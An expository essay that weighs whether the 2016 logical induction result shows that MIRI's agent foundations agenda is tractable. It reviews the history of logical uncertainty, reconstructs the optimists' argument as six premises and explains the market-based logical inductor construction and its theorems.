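# Does the quick solution of idealized problems show that agent foundations is tractable?

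## Agent foundations and the problem of logical uncertainty

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Agent foundations, its most mathematical branch, seeks exact theories of how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust itself, to help people build real agents safely. Most of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's priorities have since shifted, and in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it expected that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on.

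Logical uncertainty, one of the problems in agent foundations, is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet worked out. Philosophers and statisticians had written about it since at least 1950. In 2016 five researchers published an answer, logical induction, which is now used to argue that alignment theory can progress quickly once somebody works on it. The strength of that argument depends first on what the problem was, how hard people had tried to solve it, and how MIRI simplified it.

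### MIRI's agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) laid out MIRI's technical programme. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they saw three challenges in building one: finding a design that reliably pursues whatever goals its builders give it, specifying goals worth pursuing, and, since early systems will contain mistakes, getting the system to cooperate while its programmers fix them. Most of the questions they thought people could make progress on immediately concerned the first challenge, which they discussed under the heading "highly reliable agent designs". The phrase, shortened to HRAD, became a common name for the core of agent foundations.

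Their case against relying on tests alone starts from a circuit. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set a genetic algorithm the task of designing an oscillator on a circuit board. One of the resulting designs used the board's printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that design, so tests in simulation would have warned nobody. For a system smarter than its makers, Soares and Fallenstein concluded, good test results are not enough. One also wants to know exactly what problem the system should solve, and why this particular design solves it. The question about the particular design has to wait until such designs exist. The question about the problem is theory that people can do now, they argued, and they divided it into four topics:

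- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a world, and pursue goals in it, when the agent is itself a part of that world.
- Decision theory: what makes one available action the best, when judging the alternatives means asking what would happen if a program did something that it will not in fact do.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason reliably without being able to work out all the consequences of what one knows.
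- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how an agent can come to trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it cannot compute in advance.

The other three problems all involve logical uncertainty. An agent that predicts the outcome of a plan, or of running a program, is reasoning about consequences it has not fully computed. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a theory of such reasoning was probably necessary for understanding agents inside their own worlds and actions not taken. They added in a footnote that an agent which reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. Logical uncertainty was therefore a good choice for anyone picking one of the four problems to solve.

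### A coin and a digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a computer whose program we know but whose output we have not seen. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we might reasonably give each result a probability of 50%. We might do the same if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, since we have to look to find out how it fell. But we could work out the digit by thinking for long enough, because the definition of π already determines it, so our uncertainty about it is logical.

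Probability theory handles the coin well: Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing one's beliefs after a look. It has no room for doubt about the digit, and the reason is coherence, the agreement of a set of probabilities with the laws of logic and probability. One of those laws holds that a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it:

P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A ⇒ B.

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. In logic, A implies B unless A is true and B is false, so any true statement implies φ, including 1 + 1 = 2. Coherence then requires P(φ) to be at least P(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation requires P(φ) to be 0. A coherent reasoner is therefore already certain of the correct digit, and of every theorem of mathematics. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience.

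The same problem arises with bets. A standard defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, according to which a person with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who thinks the digit is 50% likely to be even will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is even. Anyone who has computed the digit can then choose the side of the bet that wins 50 cents from them in every possible world. The same price on the coin doesn't guarantee a loss, since the coin could have landed on either side. So by the Dutch book standard it is irrational to quote 50 cents on the digit, though that seems the obvious price for someone without a computer to hand.

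### Partial answers, 1950 to 2013

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. They say Good saw that coherence and Bayes' theorem together require omniscience, and that he proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners, who can improve their beliefs by thinking further, without new observations. A weaker condition like this allows uncertainty about the digit but does not by itself determine how much uncertainty is reasonable.

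In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman defined the ideal precisely. As Soares and Fallenstein explain his definition, a coherent set of probabilities spreads a total of 1 over all the ways of marking every sentence of a formal language true or false without contradicting the axioms or one another. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the markings that make it true, so theorems, which are true in every marking, get 1. Gaifman also asked that confidence in a general law ("for every x, such-and-such holds") approach certainty as the reasoner works through all its instances. This describes where a reasoner with infinite time should end up, but puts almost no limits on its probabilities before then. A reasoner could give 100% to each of two rival claims about a program's output until it finished running the program, and still be coherent in the limit.

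In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage observed that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking quoted this remark in his essay *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, published the same year, and proposed relaxing the rules so that an implication constrains a person's probabilities only once they know of it. Garrabrant and colleagues consider Hacking's methods close to their own in spirit but ultimately unsatisfactory. His methods give no guidance for the period before a proof, when a person suspects a connection but cannot yet show it. For example, they would let Savage's bettor assign a probability of either 50% or 3% to the same claim about the digit.

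Daniel Garber came to the question from the philosophy of science. One of Einstein's best arguments for his 1915 theory of gravitation was that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Bayesian reasoning seems to make that argument worthless, because if the evidence e is already certain, so that P(e) = 1, then the probability of the hypothesis h given e is just the probability of h. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber (1983) answered that Einstein became more confident because he discovered a logical fact, that his theory entailed the old observation. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this from the start, so even a theory of learning from experience needs an account of learning in logic. Garber also found it absurd that not knowing the smallest prime above a million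 should count as irrational when not knowing the number of books in the Library of Congress does not.

His way out was to write "h entails e" as a single sentence, h ⊢ e, and to treat it as an atom with no inner structure, like a sentence about the weather. Coherence within that small language then leaves its probability free. To stop the symbol from losing its meaning altogether, Garber added one condition:

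P(A & B & (A ⊢ B)) = P(A & (A ⊢ B)).

In words, anyone who is sure of A, and sure that A entails B, must be sure of B. Garber then proved that some coherent set of probabilities meets this condition while giving every sentence of the form A ⊢ B a value strictly between 0 and 1, apart from the trivial case in which A is a tautology and B a contradiction. This shows that doubt about logic need not be incoherent. But the proof establishes only that such probabilities exist, not what they should be, and it allows intermediate values by hiding the structure a mathematician would use to guess whether A entails B. Garber wanted something like a pocket calculator for particular problems of inference. He thought the grander project of a scientific robot able to take in everything was implausible, and MIRI's project was much closer to that.

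By 2012 the work looked more like computer science. Abram Demski proposed a logical prior, a starting set of probabilities over sentences that a reasoner could refine by thinking. One of his requirements was that the prior give some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Garrabrant and colleagues know of no earlier formal statement of this requirement. Soares and Fallenstein did not find Demski's prior fully satisfactory. Marcus Hutter and three co-authors defined another prior in 2013, which both MIRI papers describe as desirable, but that same year Will Sawin and Demski showed that no program can compute it, even approximately.

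Sawin and Demski's result applies to more than that one prior. No program can approximate the beliefs of a reasoner that avoids certainty without proof, becomes sure of true general laws in the way Gaifman asked, and is coherent in even a very weak sense. Anyone who wanted an algorithm therefore had to give up at least one of these properties, and Garrabrant and colleagues later gave up Gaifman's. The impossibility proof was at least as useful for making that choice as another candidate prior would have been.

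The problem stayed open for sixty-three years, but this is weaker evidence of its difficulty than it first appears, because few of these writers were attempting what MIRI later attempted. Gaifman was defining an ideal, and Garber was repairing an account of scientific evidence. There was also no agreed target. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that it was still unclear which properties one should want in a logical prior, and which of them one could have.

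### The reasons for idealizing

In *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI 2015), Nate Soares explained how MIRI chose its problems. The method is to ask what we would still be unable to do if the task were far simpler, for instance if we had enormous computing power and only a very simple goal. Soares then kept the problems that other researchers were unlikely to solve in the ordinary course of their work, that nobody could safely leave to a machine, and that were "tractable". By "tractable" he meant that people could do productive mathematics on them today, which is a lower bar than tractability in the sense of how much progress a given amount of further work will produce.

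Soares's example is a computer the size of Jupiter that controls factories and has the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write the program, even though a brute-force method is known for cases where the goal is a score. That method treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis about where the scores come from, discards those that contradict experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will score highest. It never has to examine the contents of a hypothesis. Diamond does not come with a score, so the machine would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and keep finding them after it had learned that atoms consist of smaller things. More computing power does not help with that, because the missing piece is an idea. Soares claims that removing the practical limits exposes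 gaps of this kind.

Soares uses chess as a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No real computer can do that, and IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, didn't beat the world champion until nearly half a century later. But Soares argued that someone with only Poe's understanding couldn't even have started on a practical program. Shannon's solution was valuable because it provided the concepts (game trees and backtracking search) that later programs approximated. Soares also cited Turing and Church on computation and Kolmogorov on probability, and concluded that people are fairly good at laying such foundations decades ahead when they put in enough effort. However, all his examples are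 successes, and he doesn't say how many attempts failed.

Soares acknowledged that it was controversial to claim that solving problems found in this way will help make AI safer whatever form AI takes. Readers quickly disputed the claim in the comments. Jacob Cannell suggested that assuming unlimited computing power may lead theorists to the wrong problem. They might study how to simulate an infinite universe, for example, when the practical trick is to avoid simulating most of it. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could also have said their field was all special cases and approximation, until Judea Pearl and others found the theory behind it in probabilistic graphical models. Cannell answered that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now displacing them nearly everywhere else.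 Cannell seems to be right about the history. His example shows that most of the engineering in a field can take a different approach even after someone finds a good theory, though it doesn't refute Soares's method.

Unlimited computing power would remove much of the problem of logical uncertainty, because the reasoner could just compute the digit of π. The idealization therefore has to be weaker than in the diamond case. The reasoner is still limited on any given day, though more theorems arrive over time, and it has to assign sensible probabilities to statements before they are proved. The theorist no longer requires it to be fast or to choose well what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues list both among the things that a good account of logical uncertainty should provide, but their own solution provides neither.

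## The argument stated in premises

In slides from 2016, Andrew Critch, who developed logical induction with Garrabrant and three others, explained how the result had changed his mind. He had not expected anyone to solve the problem this way for at least a decade. He now wanted more theorists to break unsettled philosophical questions about intelligence down into mathematics and work through them. He also thought the same approach might solve other alignment problems that seemed "out of reach", including decision theory and logical counterfactuals, the what-if questions about programs that decision theorists have to answer.

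No proponent seems to have published a fuller statement of the argument than this one, and it leaves out several steps. The six premises below are therefore a reconstruction, based on Critch's slides and on what Soares wrote for MIRI in the same period:

1. Logical uncertainty had been an open problem for decades and looked intractable.
2. Logical induction is a real solution to it.
3. The solution came quickly once a few people worked on the problem.
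4. The remaining problems in agent foundations are similar enough that researchers can repeat the success.
5. Solving an idealized problem brings a practical solution nearer.
6. Those practical solutions would help people to align advanced AI.

Premises 1 and 3 are in slight tension, because a problem that a few people solve quickly may never have been very hard, however long it had been open. The argument still works, because it only requires that the problem looked hard. If logical uncertainty looked harder than it was, the same may be true of decision theory.

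### Tractability and worth

The first four premises concern whether agent foundations is tractable, and premises 5 and 6 concern what the progress would be worth. Someone could accept the first four and still think the field wastes talented people, because it could produce many results of little value. Someone could also consistently think that the problems are vital but intractable.

Premise 5 is the hardest to classify. If the goal is a safe machine, the work includes turning a theorem into a working system, so premise 5 is also a claim about tractability. But agent foundations is a search for theories, and someone asking whether that search is tractable can set premise 5 aside until they ask what the theories are for.

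MIRI's staff made much the same distinction in *Ask MIRI Anything*, a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI 2016). A reader asked how someone with only college mathematics should judge MIRI's work. The staff separated the question of whether MIRI was working on the right problems from whether it was making reasonable progress on them, and gave evidence on each. On the choice of problems, they noted that advisers to Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had just reviewed MIRI, did not think logical uncertainty or decision theory was likely to matter for safety. On progress, they noted that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered *Logical Induction* important, but that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory in any significant way. This lack of endorsement matters for premise 4 because decision theory was one of the two problems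 that Critch hoped would be solved next.

### Three conclusions

The weakest conclusion is that people can solve problems of this kind, starting with a philosophical question and ending with a theorem. This follows from premises 1 and 2, however long the work took, because one example is enough to establish it.

Concluding that researchers could finish the rest of MIRI's agenda within years is a much bigger step. It also requires premise 3, about speed, and premise 4, about the similarity of the remaining problems. It depends heavily on premise 4, because finishing the agenda means solving everything on it, however long the hardest problem takes. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers had a 70% chance of solving each of the agenda's three other topics within ten years. If those chances were independent, the chance of solving all three would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. They probably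 aren't independent, because all three topics involve logical uncertainty and a tool that works on one may help with the others, which would raise the figure. Still, a person could be fairly optimistic about each topic and expect the agenda to be unfinished after a decade.

The strongest conclusion is that researchers could finish before advanced AI arrives. This requires the first four premises and an estimate of when advanced AI will arrive, which none of the six premises supplies. In MIRI's October 2016 fundraising case, Soares wrote that smarter-than-human AI could be 15 years away or 150. Even slow progress might be enough if it is 150 years away, but if it is 15, premise 3 must hold repeatedly. Premises 5 and 6 also matter, because finishing in time is useful only if the theory helps, and engineers would need some of the remaining years to turn it into working systems.

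Each success could also shorten the time left for the remaining problems. In June 2015 Soares said that a good formal understanding of logical uncertainty was quite likely to bring advanced AI sooner. He accepted this because he preferred ten years ending in systems with solid foundations to twenty years made up of nineteen years of hacks and one of patches. That may well be the right preference.

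### What the proponents claimed

Critch's slides cover premises 1 and 2 in most detail. He listed thirteen properties that people had wanted from good reasoning under logical uncertainty, with citations going back to the mathematician David Hilbert in 1900. He then named three things that the result had shown to be more feasible than one might think:

- Inexploitability: an algorithm can meet a fairly arbitrary set of conditions for not losing money to people who bet against it. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which in this setting guarantees, roughly, that a continuous rule for adjusting prices leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.
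- Self-trust: a reasoner can examine its own beliefs and trust them without falling into mathematical paradox.
- Outpacing deduction: a reasoner that learns from patterns can in principle get ahead of one that waits for proofs. On questions that a computer can answer efficiently, Critch described the possible lead as "uncomputably large".

The item on self-trust gives premise 4 some direct support. Vingean reflection, another topic on MIRI's agenda, also concerns trust in reasoning that one cannot check in advance, and it seemed very hard partly because of the threat of paradox.

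Critch also listed two ways in which a gambler needs less than one might think to avoid exploitation. As far as anyone then knew, its probabilities had to be well calibrated only on sequences of bets that pay out soon enough. The gambler also doesn't need built-in rules of logic, because a powerful enough method of balancing bets will learn to imitate them.

He was more careful about premise 2 than his surprise might suggest, and put the word "solved" in quotation marks. In a table comparing logical uncertainty with probability theory and the theory of rational choice, he listed axioms for the two older theories but only question marks for logical uncertainty. The new theory had a working definition and an algorithm, but no short list of principles from which the definition followed.

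Premise 3 comes mostly from Soares. In the 2016 question session, he recalled naming five big open problems a year earlier, in effect the four topics of MIRI's agenda with realistic world-models split into two. He had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Scott Garrabrant "then promptly developed logical induction", which Soares counted as serious progress on two of the five, maybe three. MIRI's research team had only three people in June 2015, so this was impressive progress for a small effort. However, "serious progress" is a weaker claim than a solution, and it gives little indication of how much of each problem remains.

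The same gap appears in MIRI's fundraising case, where Soares mentioned a "very ambitious" benchmark he had set the year before, a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in the real world. A naturalized version would drop those assumptions, and with it Soares would know how to program his diamond-making computer. Setting a 2020 target for such a theory comes close to concluding that researchers could finish the agenda within years, though the date passed without one. But Soares said only that logical induction looked like a promising step in that direction and that questions remained about how far it could go. He was asking donors for at least $750,000 and had a strong incentive to play up the result, so his restraint counts in his favour.

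One commenter on the appeal was unpersuaded, noting that an earlier "blockbuster result" from MIRI in decision theory had so far underwhelmed. The commenter bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable than its last, and lost. Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its grant, citing a machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction as one reason. This is decent evidence for premise 2, but it doesn't answer the commenter's doubt, based on the earlier result, about how regularly MIRI's successes lead to further progress.

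One reason to expect more quick solutions is that some deep problems may not be especially hard, only badly suited to the standard methods. Soares (2016) suggested this in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He thought MIRI's most interesting findings had come from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", and said that logical induction grew out of two papers, neither of them particularly compelling alone. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, made a related point without relying on logical induction. He thought much of the value of MIRI's work lay in first stating problems technically, after which some are not technically hard to solve.

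If they are right, other long-standing open problems may also be easier than they look, which is the best support for premise 4. But people tend to solve the easiest problems first, so the explanation also gives some reason to expect slower progress afterwards, and we can't use it to identify in advance which of the remaining problems are easy from an unusual angle. Critch suitably hedged his own claim with "perhaps" and "might".

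Soares agreed with MIRI's reviewers that real AI systems will run on heuristics, or rules of thumb. But he supported premise 5 by arguing that a heuristic probably won't work very well if it approximates a method that wouldn't work. MIRI therefore starts with idealized methods that no computer can run and works towards practical ones. This argument is a good reason to want a correct ideal, but a weaker reason to think that having one brings a practical method much nearer, because it doesn't estimate how much work would remain.

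Soares supported premise 6 by arguing that people are unlikely to align advanced AI without a fairly principled understanding of how it reasons. He hoped MIRI's theories would inspire techniques that are easier to understand than today's, so that developers of the first general systems would have better designs to choose from. Critch had a more academic use in mind. Game theory and much of economics assume logically omniscient agents, and he thought a theory of limited reasoners could help researchers in those fields ask questions that bear more directly on artificial agents.

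*Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors (+ Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations)*, a 2023 post by Ruthenis, defends the boldest conclusion without using logical induction. Ruthenis was "fairly optimistic" that agent foundations would produce a robust solution to alignment in time. He set a "semi-arbitrary" deadline of 2030 and expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. He started from the similarity between learning and planning, which both involve working backwards, either from an observed effect to its causes or from a desired effect to the actions that would cause it. If all thinking reverses the world's causes and effects in this way, he argued, then the last major gap is a theory of abstraction, which would explain how a small agent can do the reversing approximately. After that, one could "hire a horde of mathematicians and engineers" and give them well-defined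 problems.

So Ruthenis replaced the track record in premises 1 to 3 with the structural claim that the remaining problems are fundamentally one problem. If that were true, it would support his conclusion better than a single past success could. But he was unsure whether the idea was a real insight or a "fake framework", which limits how confident his optimism can be. One reader replied that 2030 already seemed late, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Ruthenis answered that 2030 was his target for finishing the final, large-scale stage, and that he expected to resolve the theoretical difficulties sooner.

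*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue between three people who wanted to strengthen the field, contains a more modest case for tractability. One of them argued that useful mathematical theories of agency seem achievable because people have spent few hours looking for them and there is little evidence that they can't be found. This is a reason to try that doesn't depend on the discovery of logical induction, but it gives no grounds for expecting success by any particular date.

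The two strongest rebuttals to the argument from logical induction concern premises 4 and 5. The rebuttal to premise 4 is that a single success after several years of work is too small a sample to show how quickly the other problems will be solved. The rebuttal to premise 5 is that the idealization sets aside the need to reason well in a limited time, which may be the part of the problem that matters most in practice.

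## What logical induction solved

Whether logical induction is a real solution, as premise 2 claims, depends on what a solution would have to do. In an example from Critch's slides, someone is asked for the probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7. They might sensibly answer 10% after a minute, 1% after a day of calculation and 0% in the end. Even before they calculate anything, 10% is a better answer than 50%. Critch wanted a principled theory that would explain both why 10% is the better starting answer and how the probability should change as the person thinks.

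### Shares, proofs and worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every sentence φ of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Pₙ(φ) is the reasoner's probability of φ on day n. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ that day for 75 cents each. The reasoner writes a new list of prices every day, and the sequence of lists is the market.

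The reasoner learns which sentences are true from a "deductive process", a program that adds a finite number of theorems to a list each day and never removes one. In the standard example, the list on day n, written Dₙ, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can read the list, but its task is to assign accurate probabilities to sentences before they appear there.

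Nobody knows for certain what a share is worth until a proof appears, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world here is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". As theorems accumulate, fewer worlds remain plausible.

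This way of valuing shares rewards a trader for spotting inconsistent prices, even on sentences that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each has spent $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

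### The criterion

The traders are programs. On day n a trader produces a strategy, a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell given the prices up to and including that day. It must do this in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The paper calls such traders "efficiently computable". The main change to the Dutch book argument, which requires safety against every opponent, is that Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only against efficiently computable ones.

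Strategies must also be continuous. The number of shares a trader buys may depend on the price, but it can't jump when the price moves by a tiny amount. The construction below depends on this condition.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, has a floor but no ceiling. Let Tᵢ be the cash and shares that change hands on day i, and let W(T) be the value of a holding T in the world W. Exploitation then means that the set

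{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above. The logical induction criterion is:

A market P is a logical inductor over a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits P relative to D.

In words, no opponent who works efficiently and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner.

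Suppose a reasoner prices φ at 0.60 and its negation at 0.55. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.15. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any plausible world, so the trader owes $1 and gains $0.15, without needing to know what φ is about. The criterion allows any finite number of such mistakes. But if gaps of this size recur forever, the trader has $15 after 100 of them and $1,500 after 10,000, and has never been in debt. The criterion rules out such unlimited profit, so a logical inductor must eventually close these gaps.

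This trader breaks the continuity rule if it sells a whole share of each whenever the prices add up to more than $1 and nothing otherwise. It can follow the rule by making the number of shares it sells of each equal to the gap, the amount in dollars by which the total exceeds $1. At the prices above, it sells 0.15 of a share of each and makes 0.15 × $0.15, or 2.25 cents. Its profit is still unlimited if gaps above some fixed size keep recurring. If the gaps shrink toward zero, the profit may be limited, so the two prices have to approach a total of $1 but need not equal it on any given day.

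The φ trade carries no risk, but most profitable trades involve waiting. Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears, all those shares are worthless in some plausible world, so the trader could be down 50 cents for every day it has waited. After the proof, each new share brings an immediate gain of 50 cents. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses were bounded and its gains grow without limit. But the floor on losses excludes gamblers who keep raising their stakes without limit until they win.

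### Building a logical inductor

The paper's main theorem shows that the criterion can be satisfied. For any deductive process, there is a computable logical inductor, and the proof describes a program that computes it.

The difficulty is that today's prices have to withstand today's trades, which depend on today's prices. Consider a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a trader should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and a trader should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every possible price. But a trader whose trades vary continuously with the price, and who buys at some prices and sells at others, must do neither at some price in between.

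Garrabrant and colleagues start with the case of a single trader. They define a rule for adjusting prices:

new price = old price + number of shares the trader buys,

where a sale counts as a negative purchase and the result can't go below 0 or above 1. Since the trader is continuous, so is the rule, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged.

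For example, suppose a trader thinks φ is worth 70 cents and buys 0.7 − p shares at a price of p. The new price is p + (0.7 − p) = 0.7, so the unchanged price is 70 cents, at which the trader buys nothing. A trader who wants φ at any price pushes it up to the $1 limit, but makes no profit there because a share can never be worth more than $1. Likewise, a trader who sells at a price of zero makes no profit because a share can never be worth less than zero. So the trader can't gain in any world at the unchanged prices. The program can find these prices only approximately, by searching through lists of fractions, but it can get close enough to keep the trader's gain on day n to at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, the trader never makes more than $1 in total.

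The next step is to combine all efficient traders into one. The algorithm lists every pairing of a computer program with a polynomial time limit, so the list includes every efficient trader. It runs each program for the time allowed and counts the result as no trade if the program doesn't output a valid strategy. Trader k joins on day k, so the algorithm handles only finitely many traders at a time.

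Adding up their trades would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore make many versions of each trader, one for every whole-dollar budget b. Each version makes the same trades as the original, scaled down where necessary so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. The combined trader, called a trading firm, gives the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The $5 version of the third trader, for instance, has a weight of 1/256. The budgets multiplied by these weights add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that.

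Now suppose that some efficient trader exploits the market. Its losses stay below some whole number of dollars, so the version with that budget never has to scale down its trades. The firm holds a fixed fraction of that version, and a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited. The firm can lose at most $2 on everything else, so it would exploit the market too. But the program sets each day's prices so that the firm never makes more than $1. So no efficient trader exploits the market, and the market is a logical inductor.

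The budgets also make this a method of learning. A strategy that keeps losing runs out of money and stops affecting prices, while one that keeps winning can afford to trade at full size. The traders don't have to make forecasts, unlike the experts whose forecasts are combined in common machine learning ensembles. One trader might check only whether the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1, and contribute just that piece of logic.

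### What follows from the criterion

The theorems hold for every logical inductor, not only the one just described. In most of the proofs they sketch, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that the prices lack some property, then describe a trader who could exploit its absence.

The price of each sentence φ must converge to a limit, written P∞(φ). If the price kept swinging below 40 cents and then above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

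The limiting prices are also coherent in Gaifman's sense, so the price of every theorem converges to $1. Demski's 2012 algorithm already had this property. An algorithm can get the theorems alone right in the limit just by pricing every sentence at $0 and changing the price to $1 when a proof appears. Logical induction differs in how its prices behave before the proofs appear.

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be a sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however hard they are to prove. Then

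Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove that it does so for every input. Running the program on a single input n proves it for that input, but the run might not finish until long after day n. The price on day n of "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the run to finish and make at least 5 cents. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, could reasonably trust the next one before he could check it.

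The prices come to reflect logical relationships in the same way. The slow program gives exactly one of its three possible outputs, so the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to about $1, even while nobody knows which is right. Similarly, in a sequence of groups of seven sentences, if exactly three sentences in each group are true, the seven prices in each group come to add up to about $3. Gaifman's condition was too weak to guarantee this, but logical induction guarantees it in the long run for any such relationship that an efficient program can list.

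Critch's digit example also requires a theory of what to believe when there is no pattern to find. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite subsequence in which the proportion of true sentences tends to anything other than p. For any such sequence that an efficient program can generate, Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p.

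"Logical Induction" uses an example in which φₙ is the claim that the digit of π in position Ack(n, n) is a 7. The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that these digits are soon far too hard to compute, whereas an efficient trader would have time to compute the nth digit on day n. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of φₙ tends to 10 cents. The theorem doesn't prove that condition, which is an assumption about π. Given the assumption, though, the theorem rules out a reasoner who keeps pricing such claims at 3 cents, which Hacking's approach could not do. Such a reasoner would be selling shares that pay out 10 cents on average.

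Finally, a logical inductor can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. The language of arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the prices, so some sentences are about the prices. Suppose that on each day n the price of φₙ is clearly between $0.60 and $0.70. Then the price on day n of the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between $0.60 and $0.70" approaches $1 as n grows.

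A sentence about its own price can seem paradoxical. Let χₙ be true exactly if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. The price converges to 80 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues ask us to imagine that a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely we are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. The more confident we become that the claim is true, the less likely it is to be true, so our confidence ends up very near 80%.

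There is a similar result about trust in later beliefs. Very roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, with an error that vanishes over time.

A logical inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later assigning φ more than 95%, is at least about 95%. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one because of paradoxical sentences. For example, let φ be the claim that the inductor will later assign φ a probability below 50%. If the later probability is exactly 50%, then φ is false, so the inductor correctly does not defer to its later self.

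### The score

Critch's slides do not score the thirteen desired properties they list, but the theorems and the discussion in the paper give the following results.

| Property | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Met | The construction is a program |
| Coherent in the limit | Met in the limit | The limiting prices obey the laws of probability |
| Partly coherent at finite times | Met in the limit | Errors shrink on relationships that an efficient program can list |
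| Calibrated | Met in the limit, with conditions | Needs a frequency of truth that settles down, or quick feedback |
| Able to describe its own beliefs | Met in the limit | Errors about its own prices vanish |
| Self-trusting | Met in the limit | It defers to its later beliefs, except on paradoxes |
| Non-dogmatic | Met in the limit | Undecidable sentences end strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Open to Peano arithmetic | Met in the limit | All the axioms together keep a probability above 0 |
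| Roughly inexploitable | Met | This is the criterion |
| Certain of a general law after seeing every instance | Not met | Impossible together with other properties on the list |
| Efficient | Not met | The program is far too slow to use |
| Able to focus on questions that matter for decisions | Not met | There is no way to steer it |
| Able to use old evidence | Unclear | It finds new patterns in old data, but only by brute force |

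Logical induction thus meets two of the thirteen outright and seven only in the limit, fails to meet three, and leaves one unclear. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen and count twelve as met, three as not met and two as unclear. They don't count the properties that hold only in the limit separately, though they acknowledge room to disagree about how well the algorithm achieves those.

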